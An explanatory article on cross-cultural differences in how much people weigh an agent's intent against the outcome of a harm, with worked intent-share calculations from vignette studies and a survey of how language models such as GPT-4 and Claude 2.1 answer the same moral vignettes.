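# Cultural skew in how language models weigh intent against outcome

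## What does it mean to weigh intent against outcome?

When someone causes harm, an observer can judge them by what they meant to do, by what happened, or by a mixture of the two. The mixture changes with age. Around 1930 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children thought it worse to spill a large pool of ink by accident than to make a tiny stain on purpose, while older children thought the reverse, as Cushman recounts in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (2015). Adults in different societies also differ in how much a lack of intent lessens blame. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text and human feedback produced in a few of those societies, but people in all of these societies now ask them moral questions. To find out whether the models' answers follow one society's way of weighing intent and outcome, we need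 a way to measure those weights.

### One harm, four versions

Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant. Grace fetches two coffees and puts a white powder into her friend's cup. The rest of the story can go four ways, which *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* sets out in full:

- Grace thinks the powder is sugar, and it is. Nobody comes to harm (no harm).
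- She thinks it is sugar, but it is poison, and her friend dies (accidental harm).
- She thinks it is poison, but it is sugar, and her friend is fine (attempted harm).
- She thinks it is poison, and it is, and her friend dies (intentional harm).

Psychologists call a short story of this kind a vignette. Two facts vary in this one, what Grace has in mind and what happens to her friend. Each can be harmless or harmful, so this is called a "two-by-two design". Everything else stays fixed, so a difference between two average ratings must come from the fact that changed. The accidental and attempted versions are the interesting ones because either the intent or the outcome is harmful, but not both. Cushman calls the design the workhorse of the field but thinks its simplicity is its worst flaw, for reasons discussed below.

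Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, used the design with 27 undergraduates at Beijing Normal University. The students read 40 stories about harm, each in all four versions, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. After each story they rated the action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). These were the averages:

| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
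|---|---|---|
| Harmless intent | No harm: 5.86 | Accidental harm: 3.48 |
| Harmful intent | Attempted harm: 2.32 | Intentional harm: 1.29 |

Write $N$, $A$, $T$ and $I$ for the no-harm, accidental, attempted and intentional averages. High numbers are lenient on this scale. (On a blame scale, where high numbers are harsh, every subtraction below runs the other way round.)

The **intent effect** is the average drop in the rating when intent goes from harmless to harmful:

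$[(N - T) + (A - I)]/2 = (3.54 + 2.19)/2 \approx 2.87$

The **outcome effect** is the average drop when the outcome goes from harmless to harmful:

$[(N - A) + (T - I)]/2 = (2.38 + 1.03)/2 \approx 1.71$

The **intent share** is the intent effect divided by the sum of the two:

$2.87/(2.87 + 1.71) \approx 0.63$

The **interaction** is the difference between what a bad outcome does when intent is harmless and what it does when intent is harmful:

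$(N - A) - (T - I) = 2.38 - 1.03 = 1.35$

These students gave intent somewhat more weight than outcome, but outcome still mattered a good deal. An intent share of 1 would mean that only intent counted, 0 that only outcome did, and 0.5 that they counted equally. Subtracting the outcome effect from the intent effect cancels most of the terms and leaves $A - T$, which is 1.16 here, so the intent share is above 0.5 exactly when people judge attempted harm more harshly than accidental harm.

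One of the differences within the intent effect is mitigation, which is how much better an accidental harm is rated than the same harm done on purpose ($A - I$, or 2.19 points here). A study that includes only accidental and intentional harms can measure mitigation but not an intent share, because it has no cases with a harmless outcome.

Taken at face value, the interaction means that a bad outcome counts for less when the agent is known to be malicious, and *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* reports an interaction in the same direction. But the scale stops at 1. Attempted harm averaged 2.32, so a bad outcome could have lowered that rating by at most 1.32 points, compared with the 2.38 points it took off when intent was harmless. Given these averages, the interaction had to be at least 1.06 points, whatever the students thought. Some of it may reflect how the students judged,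 but a good part may come only from the limit of the scale.

The intent share is a convenient summary rather than a standard statistic, and other researchers summarise the same kind of data differently. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) asked 623 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform to rate how intentional an act was, how harmful its result was, and how much blame the agent deserved. They predicted blame from the other two ratings and got standardised weights of 0.70 for intention and 0.26 for outcome. Those weights describe how blame varied with participants' perceptions of intent and harm, whereas the formulas above describe how judgments change when the experimenter changes the story. The two approaches agree in direction here, but their values should not be expected to match.

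### Wrong, blameworthy, punishable

Suppose Hal and Peter drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and skid on the same snow. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a child. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Many people would say the two men behaved equally badly but still balk at giving them the same sentence. Cushman (2008) opens *Crime and punishment* with this pair and examines whether the same tension appears in ordinary judgments when people are asked how much punishment someone deserves rather than how wrong the act was.

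The experiments separate what a person wants from what she believes will happen. In the coffee story, "intent" is only a belief about a powder, and the reader has to guess what Grace wants. In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether her partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Volunteers on a Harvard website each read eight stories and answered one kind of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 people per question. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each of these facts explained.

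| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Outcomes barely affected judgments of wrongness or permissibility, but explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. For all four judgments, whether people believed they would cause harm mattered more than whether they wanted to. In Cushman's intuitive example, serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you have no wish to hurt anyone.

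Percentages of variation exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they are proportional to the square of an effect. Their square roots can be used to calculate something like the intent share. For wrongness, the square roots for belief and desire add up to about 12.5, compared with about 1.7 for consequence, which gives an intent share of roughly 0.88. The same calculation gives about 0.69 for blame and 0.72 for punishment. It assumes that the effects of belief and desire simply add up, which is close to what Cushman found. So changing only the question can move the intent share by almost 0.2, with the same stories and similar participants.

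Cushman attributes people's different answers to these questions to two mental processes. The first judges whether an act was wrong from what the agent believed and wanted. The second starts from a harm and identifies who caused it. Blame and punishment depend on both. This theory makes an odd prediction, which Cushman tested by changing the ending of the story. Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Participants blamed Jenny *less* in this version than when nobody got hurt. On the two-process account, the burn makes people look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because they find that she didn't cause it. When nobody is burned, they don't look for a cause and judge her only by her bad intention. It is hard to see how a single weighing of intent and outcome would produce this result.

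*The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* reports two replications of the finding that outcomes affect punishment more than judgments of wrongness. In a further experiment, telling participants to share the victim's pain made them punish accidental harm more but did not change their wrongness ratings. The effect of outcome on blame is less stable. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, it halved when each participant saw both the lucky and the unlucky version of a story, while punishment stayed sensitive to outcome either way. People who can compare the two versions seem to correct their blame to some extent.

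All this makes it risky to compare numbers between studies. Gan and colleagues and Cushman both asked about permissibility. The averages from Gan and colleagues give an intent share of 0.63, while the conversion above gives 0.88 for Cushman (or about 0.82 counting belief alone, which is closer to what the Beijing stories varied). Gan and colleagues tested students in Beijing, and Cushman tested visitors to an American website. The stories were different too, and the Beijing students read 160 of them while Cushman's volunteers read eight, so the gap may not be cultural. A cultural comparison needs the same stories and the same question in both places.

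### Carelessness

Neither the coffee story nor the welding story indicates whether the agent was careful, which is a problem. Negligence falls between accident and intent, because a negligent agent does not mean to cause harm but should have taken more care to avoid it. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that readers who learn only that an accident happened tend to assume someone was careless, and that the worse the accident, the more carelessness they assume. On this reading, people blame Jenny for an accidental burn because they think she should have asked the teacher about the heat or handed her partner some gloves, and the burn itself may add little to the blame.

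Their first experiment used a story about a man who comes home, hears noises upstairs, arms himself and kills a stranger in his daughter's bedroom. For some of the 300 participants the stranger was a burglar, and for others a family friend with every right to be there. The man knew the same things in both cases, but participants rated him as clearly more negligent when the victim was innocent. The victim's identity affected their negligence ratings more than whether the man had picked up a baseball bat or a gun, which was the detail meant to change them.

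In a second experiment, with 241 people and a starker contrast between outcomes, perceived negligence accounted for most of the outcome's effect on blame and wrongness, but the outcome also affected punishment directly. An earlier experiment that Nobes and colleagues describe shows how strongly outcome can affect punishment. When a driver steered through a pile of leaves and hit hidden sticks, 3.1% of participants wanted a jail sentence. When the leaves hid two children, 79.8% wanted a sentence of several months or more.

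Mark Alicke, a psychologist who has studied blame since the 1980s, argues that people react to the bad result first and then find carelessness to justify the reaction. If so, perceived negligence results from blame and cannot explain it. It is hard to tell which comes first when the same people rate both blame and negligence in one sitting, and Nobes and colleagues themselves discuss the possibility that blame does. In the review chapter *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue against Alicke that a gut reaction to bad outcomes should also affect judgments of wrongness, and mostly it does not. They accept that negligence explains much of the outcome effect and that some direct effect remains, especially for punishment.

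The outcome effect in a standard vignette combines a response to the result with a guess about how careless the agent was. Because carelessness is a fact about how the agent was thinking, an intent share of 0.63 may understate how much these students cared about the agent's mind. The same doubt applies to the vignettes researchers have used in different societies. Researchers can remove much of it by stating in the story that the agent took every reasonable precaution, but most stories don't include this.

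### Putting a vignette to a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Its behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train such systems on very large amounts of data, and that the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network whenever its output is wrong. The initial training yields a base model, which can only continue text. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns the base model into something that behaves like an assistant. It may use examples of instructions carried out well, for instance, or people's preferences between two answers. Cultural skew could enter at either stage, through the text or through the people who supply the examples and preferences.

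*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used a simple prompt to present vignettes to models. It contained a line asking for a number from 0 to 10, the story, the question, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Because the prompt ends where a number should come, even a base model has a natural way to continue, so the researchers could compare base and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They drew 283 answers per story from each model, to match the 283 people in an earlier human study, and varied the setting that controls how random the output is. They state clearly that this does not amount to 283 respondents. The spread in the answers reflects chance in one system's output rather than disagreement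 between people.

They asked whether Bill *intentionally* caused the deaths. They were studying the side-effect effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. The answers show how much intent a model attributes to Bill, but not how much that intent affects its moral judgment. Measuring a model's intent share would require all four versions of a story like Grace's and a question about wrongness, blame or punishment. Each version would preferably be in a separate conversation, so that the model's answer to one could not affect the next.

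Measuring cultural skew also requires people to compare the model with. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). In the first experiment by Nobes and colleagues, 83% of the participants described themselves as British. The 27 students in Beijing were not Western, but they were young and at university, so their ratings are a poor guide to China as a whole.

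## How much do human societies differ in the weight they give to intent?

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) used one set of stories to compare how much weight 322 people in ten societies on six continents gave to intent. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania, the Himba herders of Namibia, and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji, who fish and farm. People in the other two, Los Angeles and the rural Ukrainian community of Storozhnitsa, gave intent the most weight. The researchers found no significant overall effect of intent among the Himba or the Yasawans.

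### Ten societies, four offences

In the main set of stories, a man strikes someone, takes someone else's bag, puts insecticide in the community's water or eats a forbidden food. Some versions make it clear whether he meant to. He hits the other person, or trips and hits them by accident; he steals the bag, or mistakes it for his own. Other versions leave out his intention and describe only his motives. For example, he has had trouble with the person he hits, or was hoping to make a good impression on them. Each participant heard four stories: one intentional, one accidental, one with a motive for the act and one with a motive against it. They then rated, on five-point scales, how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him.

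Changing the man's intention and changing his motive shifted the ratings by similar amounts, so Barrett and colleagues pooled the results. "High intent" means that he acted intentionally or had a motive to do it, and "low intent" means that he acted accidentally or had a motive not to. The low-intent average is therefore not a pure measure of how people judge accidents, because in half of the stories listeners had to infer from the man's motives that he probably didn't mean to do it.

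Across the ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one step harsher by about 5 on average. The statistical model estimates that this factor would be about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it.

The weight people gave to intent depended about as much on the offence as on the society. High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for eating forbidden food, an effect that could be due to chance. The weight given to intent also varied most between societies for theft. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people judged deliberate theft and poisoning far more harshly than the low-intent versions. Hadza, Himba and Yasawan participants made little or no distinction, even though people across the sample thought these two offences harmed victims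 the most.

A second set of stories tested excuses. A man hits somebody in self-defence, to reach a bucket and put out a fire, because he is mentally ill, because he mistakes two men playing for a fight and tries to break it up, or because he believes that hitting a weak person will toughen him up. Self-defence and putting out the fire were strong excuses wherever the researchers asked, including on Yasawa, and people in Los Angeles even thought self-defence praiseworthy. Mental illness and the mistake about the fight were also strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but they made no difference on Yasawa. No society accepted toughening someone up as an excuse.

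Barrett and colleagues reject the strong hypothesis that people everywhere take an agent's reasons into account in most moral judgments, especially those about harm. They retain the weaker hypothesis that such reasons play some part in moral judgment in every society.

### Adding the failed attempts

The man completes the act in all of these stories, so there is no case where, for example, he tries to poison the water and fails. The study therefore measures mitigation but not an intent share, and "intent versus outcome" is the wrong description of its results. Yasawans who rate accidental and deliberate theft alike might care a great deal about the lost bag, or they might think that taking a stranger's bag matters little, whether or not it is deliberate.

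McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, adapted the 2016 stories and added new ones about social taboos and failures to cooperate. They wrote the stories with all four combinations of intent and outcome, including those missing from the 2016 study. Their participants were 151 Yasawans (indigenous Fijians), 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 North Americans (358 American adults recruited online and 203 Canadian students). The two Fijian groups make a useful comparison because both rely heavily on family and live under the same government, but only the indigenous Fijians have a norm against guessing what goes on in other people's minds. Anthropologists call such norms "opacity of mind".

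Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts on a scale from −2 to +2. The other groups did the reverse: Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 points worse than accidents, and North Americans 0.50 points worse. McNamara and colleagues give the differences between all four versions for each group, and the formulas from the previous section turn these into intent shares (calculated before rounding):

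| Question | Group | Intent effect | Outcome effect | Intent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good or bad? | Yasawans | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | Indo-Fijians | 1.67 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| | North Americans | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Reward or punish? | Yasawans | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| | Indo-Fijians | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | North Americans | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

On the first question, the Yasawans' intent share is about 0.26 lower than that of the other two groups. This is somewhat more than the difference Cushman got by asking Americans about blame or punishment instead of wrongness, so the cultural gap is large but not enormous. It comes almost entirely from a weaker response to intent. The Yasawans' outcome effect was a little smaller than the Indo-Fijians', but their intent effect was only about a quarter of the size.

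The 0.82 for North Americans should be treated with some caution. It arises because they thought a failed attempt deserved as much punishment as a successful one, which conflicts with both Western law and Cushman's results. In a second experiment by McNamara and colleagues, Canadian students punished successful attempts more than failed ones, and their intent share for punishment was between 0.6 and 0.7.

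### Did everyone hear the same story?

In the 2016 study, Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act in the main set. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture, 2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that this showed much about their morals and suggested that they may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the right way to answer. He also objected that words like "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" may not match well enough across languages for the ratings to be compared, and that Barrett and colleagues had said little about how people in each place understood the task. The theft story, for example, takes place among strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other. According to earlier fieldwork that Sperber quotes, Yasawans also find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts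 than from people in the village.

Replying in the comments, Barrett conceded that "some, much, or all" of the variation quite possibly came from differences in how people interpreted the stories. There is a trade-off between collecting systematic data on many stories in many places and understanding any one result in depth, and his team had chosen the first. He also defended the team's reluctance to explain the pattern, because explanations that anthropologists make up tend to become attached to the data whether or not they are right. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, then asked what justified the headline claim about variation in moral judgment if the variation might lie in interpretation.

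Pointing to the middle of the scale can't fully explain the Yasawans' answers, because they distinguished the four versions in McNamara and colleagues' later experiment and had already accepted self-defence as an excuse in 2016. A habit of using only the middle of the scale also wouldn't change an intent share, as long as it shrinks the effects of intent and outcome by the same proportion.

But McNamara and colleagues also asked whether the agent had acted on purpose or by accident, and here the groups differed. Yasawans rated the accidents halfway between the two, more than a full point less accidental than the other groups did, although the stories spelled out what the agent knew or wanted. So some Yasawans may not have believed that the accidents were accidents. McNamara and colleagues mention this possibility, and point out that Yasawan beliefs about sorcery trace illness and death to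 other people's hidden intentions. Someone with such doubts may care about intent as much as anyone else. The Indo-Fijians' leniency towards accidents is also harder to interpret, because on average they considered the outcome of the accidents slightly positive.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier discusses the supplement to the 2016 paper in Cognition and Culture's *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*. He notes that Yasawans tended to rate intentional acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expected less intentional ones to do more damage to a person's reputation. Averaging the three questions can hide these opposite tendencies. Mercier guesses that trust matters. A wrongdoer can always make an offence look like an accident, so people who don't trust each other may refuse to accept that excuse.

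### Kinship and feuds

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) offer the most developed explanation for the differences. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, they argue that intent matters less where kinship organises most of life. They suggest that in such places a person's relatives and obligations already largely predict how he will behave, so there is less to gain from working out what he is thinking. Attention to intent can also be dangerous. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans may agree that he did it but disagree about whether it was an accident or murder, with nobody neutral to decide. A rule based only on the death gives them less to fight about.

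Curtin and colleagues tested whether people give less weight to intent in societies with more intensive kinship. They asked an ethnographer from each of the ten field sites, who did not know the hypothesis, about nine practices, such as cousin marriage, clans and shared ownership of land. They used the answers to build an index of kinship intensity and compared it with the 2016 judgments. At average kinship intensity, people judged deliberate theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than accidental theft. At one standard deviation above average, the gap was 0.41. The gap also shrank for physical harm and poisoning, though by less. For food taboos, the change could be due to chance.

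For physical harm, societies differed mainly in how much they excused a lack of intent. Judgments of a deliberate blow hardly changed with kinship intensity, but judgments of a low-intent blow tended to get harsher as kinship intensity rose. For theft, people in societies with more intensive kinship also judged the deliberate act a little more mildly.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The index has one value per society, so the analysis effectively has ten data points, and Los Angeles differs from a Fijian island in many ways besides kinship. The team registered their prediction only after some preliminary analysis. The societies with the most intensive kinship also differ in how much weight they give intent. The overall gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent harms was 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa but 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea,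 compared with 1.35 in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa. Curtin and colleagues describe both Yasawans and Sursurunga as judging the two kinds of harm "similarly harshly", but the Sursurunga figure is closer to Los Angeles's than to Yasawa's. The Indo-Fijians don't fit the theory well either, since they have strong family ties and gave intent a lot of weight.

The team found the same relationship in the excuse stories, but only nine societies were included because nobody had presented these stories to the Himba. The 2016 finding that self-defence is an excuse in every society therefore also rests on nine societies.

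Curtin and colleagues also searched the ethnographic record for strict liability, the rule that people answer for a harm whether or not they meant it. They found enough information to classify 38 of 146 societies. Sixteen clearly had such rules, ten were intermediate and twelve did not have them. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killer's family owed two slaves whether the death was planned or accidental. In the Albanian town of Krujë, two men were examining a revolver together when it went off and killed one of them. The community considered the other man guilty of murder, but he only had to make a payment because of the circumstances. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was intensive, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of the cases concerned deaths, so they provide little evidence of how people in these societies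 judged lesser harms, such as the theft of a bag.

### Opaque minds, dangerous acts and courts

McNamara and colleagues favour the norm against guessing at other minds as the explanation, and tested it in the second experiment mentioned above. Before judging each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. Yasawans did the same for local ancestor spirits. After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts about three-quarters of a point worse than after listing actions, and almost a full point more deserving of punishment. Their ratings of accidents did not change significantly. On the good-or-bad question, their intent share works out at 0.43 after listing actions and 0.57 after listing thoughts.

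So a short exercise shifted the Yasawans' judgments by about half the gap that had separated them from North Americans in the first experiment. It had no significant effect on the Canadians, whose share after listing thoughts was 0.58, almost the same as the Yasawans'. The samples are small and the margins of error wide. The averages are also adjusted for how intentional people thought the act was, so they can't be compared directly with the table above. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Yasawans lack the habit or the ability to use intent. It seems more likely that intent doesn't usually come to mind.

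An opacity norm may express vigilance about what others are thinking rather than indifference to it. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, cite work by the anthropologist Alan Rumsey among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who say that only God can know a person's reasons. In legal disputes, they use this to warn each other not to believe what people claim about their intentions. Ku Waru parents and children also talk about lying and deceit much more than North American parents and children do.

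Another explanation for some of the gaps, from Barrett and Saxe, is that people disagree about how much care an act requires. Where water is scarce, putting anything into the common supply may seem reckless, and "I thought it was safe" is then a poor excuse. Americans reason about negligence in a similar way when they tell someone who has unwittingly given offence that he should have known better.

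The role of formal law is less clear. Barrett and colleagues speculate that elaborate rules about intent developed in large societies where third parties settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence, and Curtin and colleagues trace the Western focus on guilty minds to medieval law. Yet these same legal systems disregard intent in some cases. A speeding driver is guilty even if he didn't know he was speeding. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, as Kupfer and colleagues point out, and many jurisdictions that once excused a dog's first bite now hold the owner responsible for it. Small societies without such courts may look closely at motive. When the Turkana of East Africa accuse a man of deserting a cattle raid, they discuss whether he was a coward before they punish him.

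### Understanding intent and setting it aside

In Madagascar, the same people hold both attitudes. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork in three regions of the island, where people believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, whether or not the couple knew they were related. Sometimes people discover the incest only because of the misfortune. The damage falls on people who did nothing wrong, and many innocent people must share the cost of the rituals that repair it.

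These villagers do distinguish accidents from deliberate wrongs in some cases. When Astuti and Bloch asked some of them about a broken bucket, they said that a neighbour who stumbles over your bucket and breaks it apologises and replaces it. If she kicks it over on purpose, there will be a fight, and you take her to the village assembly, which may make her pay something on top of replacing it. They made the same distinction between a neighbour who kills your chicken by mistake and one who does it deliberately.

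Taboos inherited from ancestors fall in between. Astuti asked fifteen adults whether a father's taboo on pork or chicken would affect his son if the boy had been abandoned in a forest as a baby and brought up by strangers. Four-fifths said no, because he doesn't know about it. The rest thought he might fall ill or go mad after eating the forbidden food.

Astuti and Bloch asked villagers in Madagascar about a brother and sister who are separated at birth, meet as adults and have sex. People answered that the couple are not at fault, since they don't know they are siblings, but that terrible things will happen to their families all the same. Astuti and Bloch argue that incest threatens kinship itself, and with it the whole order of village life, so it hardly matters who is to blame. Their evidence comes from conversation and from living in the villages, and they say it doesn't lend itself to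 statistics. It still suggests that questionnaire results can depend on which question is asked. A researcher who asked these villagers whether the couple did wrong would conclude that intent counts for a lot, while one who asked whether the families must make amends would conclude that it counts for little.

American courts make a comparable distinction. Barrett and Saxe note that a victim can receive compensation even if no one meant harm, but punitive damages require something worse, such as reckless indifference. They use such parallels to argue that no society is simply more or less "mind-minded" than another. In their view, people everywhere consider intent in some situations and not in others, and those situations are much the same across societies.

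They overreach a little in the part of their case that rests on the 2016 data. They observe that differences between societies in how they judge particular offences account for more than twice as much variation (0.64 in the statistical model) as differences between societies in the effect of intent (0.26). But the larger figure describes how harshly each society judges each offence regardless of intent. It reflects, for example, disagreement between Yasawans and Angelenos about how bad theft is. The effect of intent itself varied by similar amounts between societies (0.26), between offences (0.25) and, in a separate model, between particular combinations of the two (0.23). None of these estimates is precise, because the data cover only four offences and ten societies. They suggest that societies do differ in the overall weight they give to intent, but that a single number for each society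 would leave out more than half of the variation in its effect.

Food taboos are one of the situations where Barrett and Saxe expect intent to matter less in every society, but the evidence for this has weakened. Kupfer and colleagues report that people give intent equal weight in judging disgusting and harmful acts when the stories make it equally clear, and that this holds in Iran, where purity is a prominent moral concern. Curtin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the weak effect of intent in the 2016 food stories. Many participants may not have considered eating the food much of an offence, so a lack of intent had nothing to excuse.

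### Japan, India and China

Few of the people who ask language models for moral advice live in small societies like Fijian villages or Himba cattle camps, so comparisons between large societies are more relevant to them, but there is less evidence for these. Barrett and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Lee Hamilton and others in which intentions counted for less among urban Japanese than among urban Americans. Curtin and colleagues cite later work by Hamilton and Joseph Sanders that found a similar difference, particularly in certain contexts. They argue from it that schooling can't explain the differences between societies, since both countries are well educated. (Yasawans, who typically have nine years of school, are also evidence against that explanation.) McNamara and colleagues add that people in India also focus less on intent than Americans. All three teams report the direction of these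 differences but not their size.

Indo-Fijians had the same intent share as North Americans on the good-or-bad question, even though they think of people largely in terms of their relationships. Most are Hindu or Muslim, and their ancestors came from India as indentured labourers between 1879 and 1912. The result may not hold for India, because a century in Fiji may have changed the group, and one village with its surroundings can't represent a country of more than a billion people. But it counts against treating "collectivist" societies as a single group that cares less about intent.

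The Beijing students in the previous section had an intent share of 0.63 when they rated how permissible an act was, close to the 0.67 of the North Americans here. The stories and scales were different, so the match may be a coincidence. Other evidence from China is very different. Curtin and colleagues collected clan rulings, including one from the 1940s concerning the Yi, a minority in the south-west. A man had accidentally killed another man's son, and the clan decided that he must die for it. He twice tried to kill himself and failed, and escaped the sentence only because the victim's father died and nobody else would insist on it.

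Large Western countries aren't uniform either. Barrett and colleagues mention a study in which American Christians gave more weight to intentions than American Jews did. An average for "the United States" or "China" therefore depends on whom the researchers asked, and perhaps on when. Curtin and colleagues note that clans and extended families have lost much of their influence in China and Japan since the middle of the twentieth century. If they are right about kinship, people in both countries should have come to give intent more weight over those decades, but testing that would require judgments from more than one point in time.

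## How do language models weigh intent and outcome in English?

Most of the direct evidence about models comes from English vignettes that psychologists and philosophers wrote for human participants. It bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether changing the intent changes the model's verdict, whether changing the outcome changes the verdict, and whether changing the outcome changes the intent that the model attributes to the agent. A model could show one of these effects strongly and another hardly at all.

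Much of this work is also old for the field. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested four models released in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. They gave each model eight published experiments, told it to answer in the format of the original questionnaires without explanation, and usually collected 100 responses per experiment. Three of the experiments concern intent or outcome. These models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

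### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a story in which a company's vice-president tells its chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. A second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout.

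In both versions, the chairman knows about the side effect but doesn't care about it. Yet 82% of the people who read the first version said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally, a difference known as the side-effect effect.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro split 100% to 0%. Every valid answer to the harmful version called the side effect intentional, and every answer to the helpful version called it unintentional. Llama 2 was less extreme. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.39 and the other three models scored 1. Knobe's percentages work out at about 0.59 on the same measure, so three models exaggerated the human pattern and one fell short of it. (The effect is stronger in fine-tuned models than in base models, as Raimondi and colleagues found.)

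Almeida and colleagues also asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 tended to give more of both than people did. Claude 2.1's ratings differed less between the harmful and helpful versions than people's did, even though its answers about intention differed as much as possible. So a model can attribute far more intent to a harmful act than to a helpful one without a matching difference in how much it blames and praises.

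Philosophers disagree about whether the human effect is a mistake. Many think moral disapproval distorts people's use of a nonmoral concept, while Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people understand intentional action. Either way, the effect makes an intent share harder to measure. Suppose a story keeps the agent's attitude fixed and changes only whether a foreseen side effect is good or bad. A researcher would record the change in blame as an outcome effect, but some of it could arise because the model treats the harmful side effect as intentional and the helpful one as unintentional. The story about Grace's coffee largely avoids this problem because Grace foresees no harm in the accidental version.

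Two studies looked at motives instead. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for more services than she provided, and he tells a national newspaper. The models rated how far they agreed with twelve statements about his motives, such as that he wanted to make others look bad, and sixteen about his character. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B judged the case much as people did but attributed different motives to Dr Bauer. The direction of the difference is in the title of the other study, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026).

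This is in slight tension with the chairman results, where most of the models were quicker than people to see a harm as intentional. The two findings are compatible because someone can harm the environment intentionally, in the sense that Knobe's readers had in mind, without malice towards it. But a model that plays down malice might also be lenient when a story leaves the agent's motive open, as did half of the main stories that Barrett and colleagues used in ten societies.

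### Two drunk drivers

The chairman knows exactly what his program will do, so his story can't show how models react to luck. To study this, Almeida and colleagues turned to hindsight bias, which they introduce with two equally drunk drivers much like Cushman's Hal and Peter. John hits a pedestrian, and Paul gets home without incident. Once people know that John hit someone, they think an accident was more likely all along and that John was more careless than Paul for having driven.

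Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) measured this with two groups of participants, who read the same story with either a bad or a neutral ending. Before learning the ending, participants estimated how likely the bad result was, and the two groups gave similar estimates. They then learned what had happened and answered six questions: how likely the bad result had been, whether the agent had good reason to believe it wouldn't happen, how reckless and how negligent the agent was, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserved. The group that read the bad ending gave harsher answers to five of the six questions.

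The largest of these effects was a Cohen's d of 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and at this size the two groups' answers overlap by about two-thirds. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects on the six questions ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, and at 5.97 the two sets of answers hardly overlap.

Part of this gap arises because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, and a narrow spread inflates d. Dividing by the human spread instead would lower the range to very roughly 0.8 to 3.2. The smallest effects would then be similar to human ones, but Claude 2.1's effects on recklessness and negligence would still be around 3.

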